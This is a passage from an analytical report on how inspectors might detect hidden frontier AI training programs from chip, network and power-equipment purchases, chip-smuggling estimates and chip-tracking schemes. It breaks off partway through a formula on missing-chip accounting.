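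An owner can also make the site less visible. Wasil's team mentions masking the energy use, placing the data center inside a power plant, and dividing the computing among several smaller sites. Twenty sites of 5 megawatts would need no large transformer and would resemble ordinary commercial buildings in grid data, though their dense racks would still need the same special cooling. A data center inside a power plant could use electricity that never enters the grid, so its use would not appear in grid data, and observers could attribute much of its heat to the plant's own cooling towers.

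Supplier records are also harder for foreign inspectors to get when a country makes the equipment itself. A Chinese data center can buy its transformers, generators and chillers from Chinese factories, and a foreign inspector would see those sales only if China agreed to hand over the records. When a country imports nearly all of its heavy electrical equipment, the suppliers are abroad, and their governments can ask them where each unit went.

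## AI chips and networking: cluster size, and training against inference

An order for liquid cooling can show that a site will run AI chips, but in the example above the chance of a frontier training run was still only about one in five. Orders for the chips and the network that links them give more direct evidence about whether such a run is planned. Frontier runs need a great many chips, so analysts usually look at the size of an order first.

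### How many chips a frontier run needs

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform in it. In September 2025 the largest published estimate was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4, a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI). RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) took that figure from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing. The number of chips behind such a run is:

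chips = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a run achieves in practice. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume 40% and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the sum is:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips

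Berg and Ho also assume that a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts and that cooling and other overhead add 10%. At those rates, 145,000 chips need about 200 megawatts, twice the load of the site in the previous section.

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers have probably done larger runs since Grok 4, but they often keep these figures secret. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a frontier run a year after Grok 4 would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 720,000 H100s 100 days.

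The table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes and run lengths. The last column gives the number of sites that held that many H100-equivalents in mid-June 2026, counted from Epoch AI's rounded figures.

| Operations | Length of run | H100s needed | Site power | Known sites at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | One year | 40,000 | 56 MW | 37 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 200 days | 72,000 | 101 MW | 30 |
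| 5 × 10²⁶ | 100 days | 145,000 | 203 MW | 19 |
| 10²⁷ | 100 days | 289,000 | 406 MW | 7 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 100 days | 723,000 | 1,015 MW | 2 |

A hidden program willing to spend a year training a model of Grok 4's size could use far fewer chips. It could train the model on a 40,000-chip cluster, an ordinary size by 2026 standards, but the model would be further behind its rivals when finished.

Newer chips also need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, come to about 845 watts of computing equipment per H100-equivalent, compared with Berg and Ho's figure of 1,275 watts per H100 for H100 servers. Dividing the power of a site like this by the H100 figure would undercount its computing by about a third.

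### A large cluster is no longer a rare purchase

xAI's first big site, Colossus 1, was the largest known when it opened in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The number of sites holding at least 145,000 rose from none at that time to one by the end of February 2025, five by mid-September, when the Grok 4 estimate was current, and 19 nine months later. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1. By late November 2026, at least five sites each held more than 750,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the largest run in the table.

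These counts cover only sites that were already operating, because projected dates slip. In the June list, Amazon's site in Canton, Mississippi, was projected to reach about 510,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026. A month later, Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) moved that expansion to early 2028.

The estimates are rough, but not rough enough to change the conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimates for all 19 sites were too high by that factor, 13 sites would still each hold at least 145,000 H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of Epoch AI's text, says that the list covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing in March 2026, though the largest sites are the least likely to be missing. The other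 15 million H100-equivalents could in principle fill another hundred sites of this size, but many of those chips are in smaller sites.

How much one more large order reveals depends on how many are normal. Suppose that lawful owners open λ sites of this size in some period, on average, that a hidden program would add one, also on average, and that the openings are independent. An analyst who sees n sites open then has a likelihood ratio of:

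((λ + 1) / λ)ⁿ ÷ e

where e is about 2.718. In the nine months to mid-June 2026, 13 American sites passed the 145,000 mark. With λ = 13, seeing a fourteenth has a ratio of 1.04, so it reveals almost nothing. In a country where λ is 0.1, seeing a single site has a ratio of about 4 and raises a 5% prior to about 18%. (The value of 0.1 and the prior are illustrative.)

Eighteen of the 19 sites are in the United States and one is in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents at most. An order for 145,000 chips would be more unusual in China than in Texas, but it still would not be strong evidence of a hidden program, since China's large technology companies have an obvious commercial use for that many.

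Most large buyers are not training frontier models either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that 12 to 16 million were probably running worldwide, so the five used 38 to 51% of them. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving customers, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If all five divided their computing this way, final training runs used less than a quarter of it, and at most about 13% of the world's total.

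A company with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could also do the Grok 4 run on about 8% of its chips, without buying anything.

### Chips sold mainly for inference

Training is mostly arithmetic. During inference, a model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time and has to reread its stored numbers from memory for each one, so the chip's memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed.

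A chip's H100-equivalent rating can differ widely from its relative speed at inference. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, performs about 15% as many operations a second as an H100 in the number format used to calculate H100-equivalents. But according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, it is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference.

Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, northern China, holds an estimated 213,211 H20s. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, counts them as 31,885 H100-equivalents. By IFP's figure for inference, the same chips would do the work of about 256,000 H100s. Epoch AI's June list had put the site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, which is also what an analyst would get by assuming that all of its 169 megawatts powered H100 servers. By Globaia's count, the site would need at least 15 months to train Grok 4, but by IFP's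 figure it is among the larger inference sites in the world.

An order for H20s is no longer the evidence against a training program that it would have been a few years ago. In April 2025, IFP argued that inference had become part of making a frontier model. Developers use inference chips to generate synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for other models to learn from. They also use them for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones.

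IFP's immediate concern was an order by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion. American rules banned the use of such chips in a Chinese "supercomputer", which meant roughly 2,700 or more H20s in one place. IFP calculated that the three companies would have had to split the order among about 500 separate clusters to obey the rule, although large clusters are more efficient. This is a good likelihood-ratio argument, because such a large order would be very strange for a buyer that intended only small clusters and natural for one that intended large ones. Nvidia soon disclosed that the US government had reached the same view.

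The size of the order is much weaker evidence that the buyers wanted the chips for training, since a company answering requests from hundreds of millions of people would also want large clusters. IFP's evidence for training was Tencent's model Hunyuan-Large, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That would have taken four to nine months on fewer than 2,700 H20s, and IFP thought Tencent had probably used more chips to finish sooner. But the instructions Tencent published for H20s cover only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. IFP says an independent analysis confirmed that H20s were used in training. If so, the released model is better evidence of how Tencent used its chips than the order is.

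### The network between the chips

Fast links between servers are a poor way to tell training from inference. Inference needs less communication between distant chips, but a single copy of a large model no longer fits on one server. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes, so every answer requires at least two servers working together. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for comparing inference hardware that accounts for communication between chips as well as memory and arithmetic.

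Rack-scale systems make it even harder to tell training from inference. Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell chips behave almost like one very large chip because the links inside the rack are so fast. They suit training, but also inference on models too big for a smaller machine. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes these racks running large training jobs, but cloud companies buy the same product for customers who only run inference. An order for such racks shows that the buyer wants AI computing, but it is only weak evidence that the buyer plans to train models.

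The number of chips that a network joins at full speed is a better clue than the speed of any one link. A common design stacks switches in layers. With 64-port switches, for example, two layers can connect 2,048 chips using 96 switches, so that every chip can reach every other at full speed. Three layers can connect 65,536 chips but need 5,120 switches. An inference operator could instead divide those chips into 32 separate groups of 2,048, which would need only 3,072 switches. The single network therefore needs about 8 switches per 100 chips, compared with about 5 for the separate groups.

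The same reasoning applies to optical links. Copper cables carry these signals only a few meters, so most connections between racks use glass fiber with a small optical device at each end. Ordinary data centers buy these links by the thousand, so an invoice for "optical links" has a likelihood ratio of about 1. In the example, however, the single network needs two switch-to-switch links per chip, while the separate groups need only one.

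An analyst who knew both the chip order and the network order could check whether the network would connect all the chips at full speed, which would suggest frontier training. But a cloud company may buy such a network so that it can rent the chips for either training or inference, and a company training a model may save money by accepting slower links between distant parts of the building. If 90% of frontier training sites and 30% of other AI sites would buy a single full-speed network, the purchase is 3 times as likely at a frontier training site. If most cloud companies come to value the flexibility and 70% of the other sites buy one, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

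### Link-speed limits and small, scattered purchases

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, also uses link speed to define a cluster. It would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if the connection between them carried more than 25 gigabits a second, or if the owner linked them to work on a task together. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 gigabits a second because it is slower than the links in AI hardware but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident.

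The limit works by slowing training. Suppose a run has to send a trillion one-byte numbers over a single connection. Those 8,000 gigabits would take more than five minutes at 25 gigabits a second. A large cluster, whose chips share the traffic over thousands of faster links, can do this in seconds.

Ordinary data centers also have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, which they use to serve web pages, so the limit separates data centers from homes and offices but does not identify training. An analyst who sees a fast link can conclude only that the building is a data center. If all the links are slow, any training there would be inefficient, but it could still be taking place.

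MIRI found that an evader could get around its draft by spreading a training run over many small groups of chips, each below the registration limit, and denying that they were connected. The draft already forbade this, but an inspector who found one group could not easily prove what it was for. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on a cluster's fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many groups. Those figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, so they may be far off.

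When a hidden program scatters its buying across many small orders, each order provides almost no evidence. University departments and small companies also buy servers with a few AI chips, so the likelihood ratio for such a purchase is close to 1. But if, for illustration, a country's small buyers normally take 1,000 such servers a year and one year they take 10,000, the extra 9,000 need an explanation even though each sale looks innocent. Only someone who can add up all the sales would notice, which is one reason MIRI wants governments to locate most existing chips on the day an agreement begins. MIRI also expects scattered equipment to be discovered through people, since technicians would have to install and maintain it at tens of thousands of places.

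### Equipment that smooths power swings

One purchase comes close to being specific to large training runs. In a synchronized run, all the chips compute, pause to communicate, and resume at the same time. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds at each pause. If 145,000 chips each draw 700 watts at full load, the site's demand falls by about 80 megawatts at each pause and then rises again.

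Power grids must constantly balance supply and demand, so swings like this can damage equipment or cause blackouts. According to *EasyRider*, authorities have refused some new data centers for this reason. Esha Choukse and other engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described the problem in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (August 2025), and other groups have since designed equipment to solve it. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that turns the swings into gradual changes. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes electronic filters, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) combines several energy-storage devices.

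*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* explains that these swings add up across a whole site only when most of its chips work on a single job. A site serving customers runs thousands of unrelated jobs, whose swings largely cancel out. An operator who buys smoothing equipment therefore probably expects to run large synchronized jobs.

Not finding smoothing equipment is much weaker evidence than finding it, because operators can smooth power use in software. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* describes software that makes the chips draw extra power when the training job's power use would otherwise dip. On a very large training cluster, it removed the swings completely. This wastes electricity, but a hidden program might readily accept that. If 40% of frontier training sites and 2% of other AI sites would buy smoothing equipment, an order has a likelihood ratio of 20, while the absence of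 one has a ratio of 0.61 and lowers a 20% estimate that a site does frontier training only to about 13%.

Power-smoothing equipment may not remain a useful indicator. If manufacturers build it into every rack they sell, inference operators will buy it too, and the ratio will fall to about 1. Wind farms and steelworks also buy batteries and filters to steady their power, so an analyst needs to know that the site has AI chips before drawing any conclusion.

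### Which purchases separate training from other AI work

The table starts with a site that the analyst knows will run AI chips and that has a 20% chance of being a frontier training site, as in the previous section. All the numbers are illustrative. The last column assumes that 40% of frontier developers' orders are for generating synthetic data and practice attempts, and that those orders look just like orders from other AI companies.

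| Order | If for frontier training | If for other AI work | Ratio | Chance of frontier training | Chance if 40% of frontier orders are for generating data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center AI chips of any kind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Only chips sold mainly for inference | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 8% | 13% |
| Rack-scale systems | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 25% | 23% |
| One full-speed network for the whole site | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% | 35% |
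| Power-smoothing equipment | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 83% | 76% |

Buying chips and rack-scale systems is strong evidence of AI computing but of almost nothing else. Only the site-wide network and the power-smoothing equipment move the estimate far toward frontier training, and an analyst should not simply multiply their likelihood ratios. The huge synchronized jobs that cause power swings need a large network, so nearly every buyer of smoothing equipment will also have bought the network. Once the smoothing equipment is known, the network adds little, and the combined ratio is closer to 20 than to 60.

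The last column shows how much the change in training methods has weakened the evidence. Purchases that point to training now do so less strongly, and an order for inference chips is weaker evidence against it. A frontier developer might train the first version of a model at one site and generate the data for its reinforcement learning at several others, none of which would look like a training site.

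Like the cooling orders, none of these orders bears on concealment.

### Observations of use

The same chips can train a model one month and run it for customers the next, so even a complete list of purchases doesn't show how the chips are used. TechSpot quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much. For example, Epoch AI has estimated the Mississippi site's chips, power and cost, but its entry for the site marks Anthropic's use of it as speculative.

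Records from the software that assigns chips to jobs would be far better evidence. If they show most of a 145,000-chip cluster working on one job for weeks, there are few explanations other than a frontier training run. If, for illustration, 90% of frontier training sites and 0.5% of other AI sites had such a record, finding one would multiply the odds by 180 and raise the 20% estimate to 98%. Operators can falsify records, so an inspector would want to check them against something harder to fake, such as traffic on the internal network or measurements from the chips.

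An outsider may be able to see the site's electricity use. The energy monitoring that Wasil's team proposed measures total consumption, but second-to-second changes are more informative. Regular swings of tens of megawatts, repeating at every training step, would be strong evidence of one large synchronized job. Smoothing equipment hides these swings, so an analyst should look for either the swings or a purchase of that equipment. An operator who smooths the load with software shows neither sign, but a load that stays almost flat around the clock would still be odd for an inference service, since demand usually falls at night.

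A published model can also reveal a training run after the fact, as Hunyuan-Large did, but a hidden program can keep its model private. The best evidence may then come from the cluster's operators, who know what it is running.

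## Secret and smuggled purchases of AI chips

Unlike the orders for cooling plant, chips and switches, a smuggled chip is a sign of concealment, because someone lied to get it. Since October 2022, American rules have required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers have supplied Chinese buyers anyway. The smugglers deceive American officials and manufacturers, but once the chips are in China, vendors can sell them legally. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, purchases by Chinese research institutes are a matter of public record. An analyst looking for a hidden program therefore needs to know whether the buyer conceals the computing as well as the import.

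### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of smuggled chips had reached China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing and 3% of the world's. These figures exclude chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

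Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first starts from indictments and newspaper investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors charged people at the server maker Super Micro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's catalog of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000, and Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

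Epoch AI then discounts the allegations that may be false and scales up the rest for smuggling that nobody noticed. A rough version of the sum counts three quarters of the Super Micro hardware, which is the middle of Epoch AI's range, and assumes that half of the Megaspeed chips reached China. It also takes Epoch AI's median guesses that 80% of the reporting is accurate and that investigators detect about 25% of smuggling:

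(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this method. If investigators detect only 10% of smuggling, the rough sum rises to 1.5 million, and if they detect 80%, it falls to 190,000. Those results nearly match the ends of Epoch AI's range for the method, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI based its guess partly on estimated detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

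The two big cases are also unproven. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million of servers reached China, though they suggest that most of the rest did too. The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. The missing Megaspeed chips might be in a warehouse or at a site the catalog omits, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China.

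The second method multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It gets a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. To combine the two methods, it averages random draws from both, which gives a narrower range than either. The narrower range is justified if the methods' errors are unrelated, but both use some of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

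Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 169,000. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor counts from CNAS, and a third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure.

### Who buys the chips

These totals cover a route into China that supplies many kinds of buyer, and the known buyers are mostly commercial. One broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Another vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The sellers and customers in the reporting CNAS collected include many resellers and start-ups.

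Some of the best-known Chinese AI developers may be among the buyers. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of smuggled chips, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, which relays an AFP report. Nvidia called such claims far-fetched. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claimed in a post quoted in Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) that traces in the published models of DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies showed that the companies had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Nobody appears to have checked his claim independently. Even if he is right, a company that lawfully rented Blackwells in Malaysia would leave the same traces. A company that publishes its models is also not running a hidden program, even if it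 conceals what hardware it used.

The Chinese state also buys restricted chips. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in larger contracts for universities and research institutes, most of which have ties to the government and the defense industry. In trade records for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, these shipments would hold about 440 chips. Together, the two sets equal about 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

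Training a model of Grok 4's size on 56 H100s would take about 700 years, so the university contracts are no evidence of a hidden frontier run. They could still matter to someone looking for a weapons program, since calculations for weapons design need far fewer chips. The universities' defense ties are only modest evidence of that. If every university doing secret weapons work has such ties and 60% of other large technical universities do, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7. (This figure and the other probabilities below are illustrative.)

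In a larger case of alleged sales to the state, American prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, in October 2026 with smuggling more than $300 million of servers. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly sold them to the Chinese government, while the Bloomberg story in the Straits Times mentions only buyers in China. One order in the case was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million buys about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each holds eight. That many chips could train a model the size of Hunyuan-Large in about 12 days, but one the size of Grok 4 would take almost five years. A government also has many ordinary uses for them, such as running models for its ministries.

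Other recent cases show only part of the route. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, over the sale of 130 advanced servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). GZERO Media puts the number at 74 servers, worth about $40 million. In November, Bloomberg reported that a Chinese company founded by Megaspeed's Alice Huang had obtained smuggled chips that a Shanghai data center used. Mohan (2026), in *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*, notes that the opening of the Bloomberg story does not explain how the chips reached China or whether Huang had a role. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with American inspections, and Singapore is still investigating it. Later that month, CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies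 in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Such resale is common, and the final buyer might be anyone.

### How often a smuggled chip has an ordinary purpose

Epoch AI's totals allow a rough upper bound if we assume that China had a hidden frontier training program that needed 145,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train Grok 4 in 100 days, and smuggled in all of them. The table shows the share of all smuggled chips that would go to the program, and the chance that a randomly chosen smuggled chip is for such a program if there is only a 5% chance that the program exists.

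| Smuggled through 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Program's share, if it exists | Chance for a random chip, if the program has a 5% chance of existing |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 660,000 | 22% | 1.1% |
| 1,600,000 | 9% | 0.5% |

On these assumptions, about 99% of smuggled chips go to resellers, companies, universities and government offices for purposes other than a hidden program. Those purposes include military research, so the figure doesn't measure how harmless the buyers are. An analyst who thought a hidden program was 50% likely would get 11% from the median total.

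The known cases don't justify lowering these figures much. Sellers who need customers advertise, so journalists can find them, and Epoch AI notes that a scheme kept inside one organization is harder for outsiders to learn about. A hidden program would probably arrange its own imports, so the lack of news reports about one is weak evidence that none exists.

Smuggling also points slightly toward secrecy. American rules restrict where a chip goes more than who uses it, so a company in Shenzhen can often lawfully rent chips in Malaysia. A secret program would avoid renting from a foreign company that could see its workload. If 90% of secret programs that want banned chips would smuggle them in, compared with 40% of ordinary companies, a smuggled purchase has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 in favor of a secret program. But a secret state program might instead use Chinese chips from Huawei, which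 are slower to work with but involve no smuggler and leave no American record. If half of such programs did, the share that smuggles would fall to 45% and the ratio to about 1.1. As with the banned valve in an earlier example, nearly every buyer of a forbidden item has a reason to hide the purchase.

### Planned and delivered chips in Xinjiang

*China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* (Bloomberg News, July 2025) reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts. The reporters had read investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. The Decoder counts 39 sites, in Xinjiang and Qinghai, and says that about 70% of the capacity would be in one complex near Yiwu. That share would be about 80,500 H100s and H200s, enough to train a model of Grok 4's size in about six months.

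These were plans, and the documents did not include a source for the chips. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 of them or could do so. 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, reports that former American officials thought only about 25,000 banned chips were in China. Epoch AI's later range for 2024 alone was much higher, at 66,000 to 440,000 chips, so the shortage may have been less severe than the officials thought. The headline of The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* presents the plan as a delivery, although the article itself questions whether China can get the chips. If only a quarter of the planned chips reached Yiwu, the six-month run would take about two years.

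The plans are also poor evidence of a hidden program because the builders filed them with local governments and advertised for suppliers. They were open about everything except the supply of chips. One company, Nyocor, planned to lease 250 servers to Infinigence AI, which rents out computing power. If 60% of commercial sites and 5% of hidden ones would leave such a public record, the record is one twelfth as likely at a hidden site as at a commercial one, and finding it lowers a 5% suspicion that a given site is hidden to below half a percent.

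### A secret American order for running models

In May 2026 the New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to get advanced AI chips for American spy agencies (reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*). Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was moving $800 million from other uses to get computing capacity sooner.

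The officials said that the agencies wanted to run the latest commercial models on their classified networks. Some new models, including the newest versions of ChatGPT, needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which those networks lacked. The classified networks never connect to the public internet, so the agencies can't rent spare capacity in a commercial data center. Secret work therefore needs its own hardware, even when it only involves using a finished model to sort through intercepted messages.

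A foreign analyst who learned only the price, the chip and the secrecy could easily have suspected a training program. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $9 billion would buy about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Even if half the money went into buildings, power and cooling, the rest would buy about 250,000, enough for a frontier training run. But if a secret training program and a classified service for running models were equally likely to produce such a request, the request wouldn't favor either explanation (a likelihood ratio of 1). The analyst could distinguish the two by learning that several agencies needed the chips, that commercial providers would host them and that the agencies already had particular models in mind.

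The order also shows why an analyst should specify what the hidden program does. An agreement that limited the training of new models would still permit a classified network that only runs models, so someone checking that agreement should count such networks under the hypothesis that there is no hidden training above the limit.

### What the Commerce Department's red flags test

Sellers see more of a chip order than foreign analysts do. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, gave them a list of 11 warning signs in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Most of the signs concern the customer's identity and address. The table gives illustrative chances for four of the signs, starting from a 10% chance that an order will be diverted.

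| Warning sign | If someone will divert the chips | If the order is honest | Ratio | Chance of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer bought no such chips before October 2022 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Little or no presence online | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% |
| Unknown address for delivery or installation | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% |
| Data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 74% |

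The first sign is weak because the AI boom began at about the same time as the export controls, so many honest cloud companies are new customers too. The last sign is strong because a real operator knows how much power its building has, while a front company may not have a building.

All four signs have a ratio near 1 for the purpose of the purchase. A trader can use a front company to hide a shipment for an appliance maker or for a weapons laboratory, and the seller sees the same front company either way. If about 1% of diverted chips go to hidden training, as in the median row of the earlier table, a 74% chance of diversion means only about a 0.7% chance that the order supplies a hidden training program.

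A few items in the guidance concern how the chips will be used. Sellers should check whether the order fits the customer's line of business and look more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more, which could train models for Chinese companies. At the power use per chip that Berg and Ho assume, 10 megawatts can run about 7,100 H100s, so this threshold measures capability rather than intent.

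BIS also suggests asking cloud companies to promise that they won't train models for parties with headquarters in China. A signed promise is very weak evidence of honesty, because a customer who intends to break it would sign too. If 95% of dishonest customers and 99% of honest ones sign, a signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.96. A refusal is more informative, with a ratio of 5, though some honest customers refuse because they don't want to disclose their clients.

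Purpose also matters legally, because an exporter may need a licence if it knows that a model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS warns companies against deliberate ignorance. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments. A tracker can show that a server went to China, but an analyst still has to find out who is using it and for what purpose.

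### Counting chips instead of looking for sites

Governments could extend tracking from single shipments to all AI chips. If they knew how many chips exist and where each one is, they could look for missing ones without judging individual orders. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors would do better to track chips than to search for secret data centers.

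Their main reason is that a government could divide the computing among small sites. Twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each would hold 100,000 chips, and each would need only about 6 megawatts, below the 10-megawatt threshold in the BIS guidance. In 2023 about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts. Training one model across all twenty sites would cost more, perhaps 30% more in Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical case, but a government could accept that.

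Scher and Thiergart add that chips are closer than data centers to what an agreement would regulate. At the time, over 80% of data-center power went to work other than AI, so inspectors looking for data centers would spend most of their time at irrelevant ones, some of them running sensitive government networks. Their last reason is that, by their count, fewer than 20 factories can make advanced chips, which makes it much easier to follow chips from the factory than to find them later. They still recommend watching data-center construction, since each method may catch what the other misses.

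*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes an agreement between the United States and China based on this approach. Under its "Plan A", both governments would audit the chip factories, trace existing chips and move them to data centers the other side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, explains that most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia would lead inspectors to most of the others. The plan's developers expect inspectors to find about 98.5% of the chips.

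The project's own estimate is an 80% chance that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and both sides worked competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even 200,000 could do a Grok 4-sized training run in about 73 days. Such a model would be far behind the frontier by then, and the project thinks a hidden effort of this size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

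"Unambiguous evidence" is a high standard. The United States might strongly suspect a diversion long before it had proof, so China could divert less without raising any suspicion. The estimate is also the project's judgment about how two governments would behave under an agreement that neither has proposed, and there is no past case to test it against.

### What a missing chip would show

Inspectors who count chips will never get the books to balance exactly. Chips fail, owners scrap them, and clerks record the wrong serial numbers. A gap is evidence of a hidden program only if it is larger than these ordinary losses would explain. Suppose that the ordinary gap averages 1% of all chips and that a hidden program would add 0.25%, which is 500,000 chips out of 200 million. If inspectors then find a gap of 1.25%, and the ordinary gap follows a bell curve, the likelihood ratio is:

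e^(0.25² ÷ (2 × s²))

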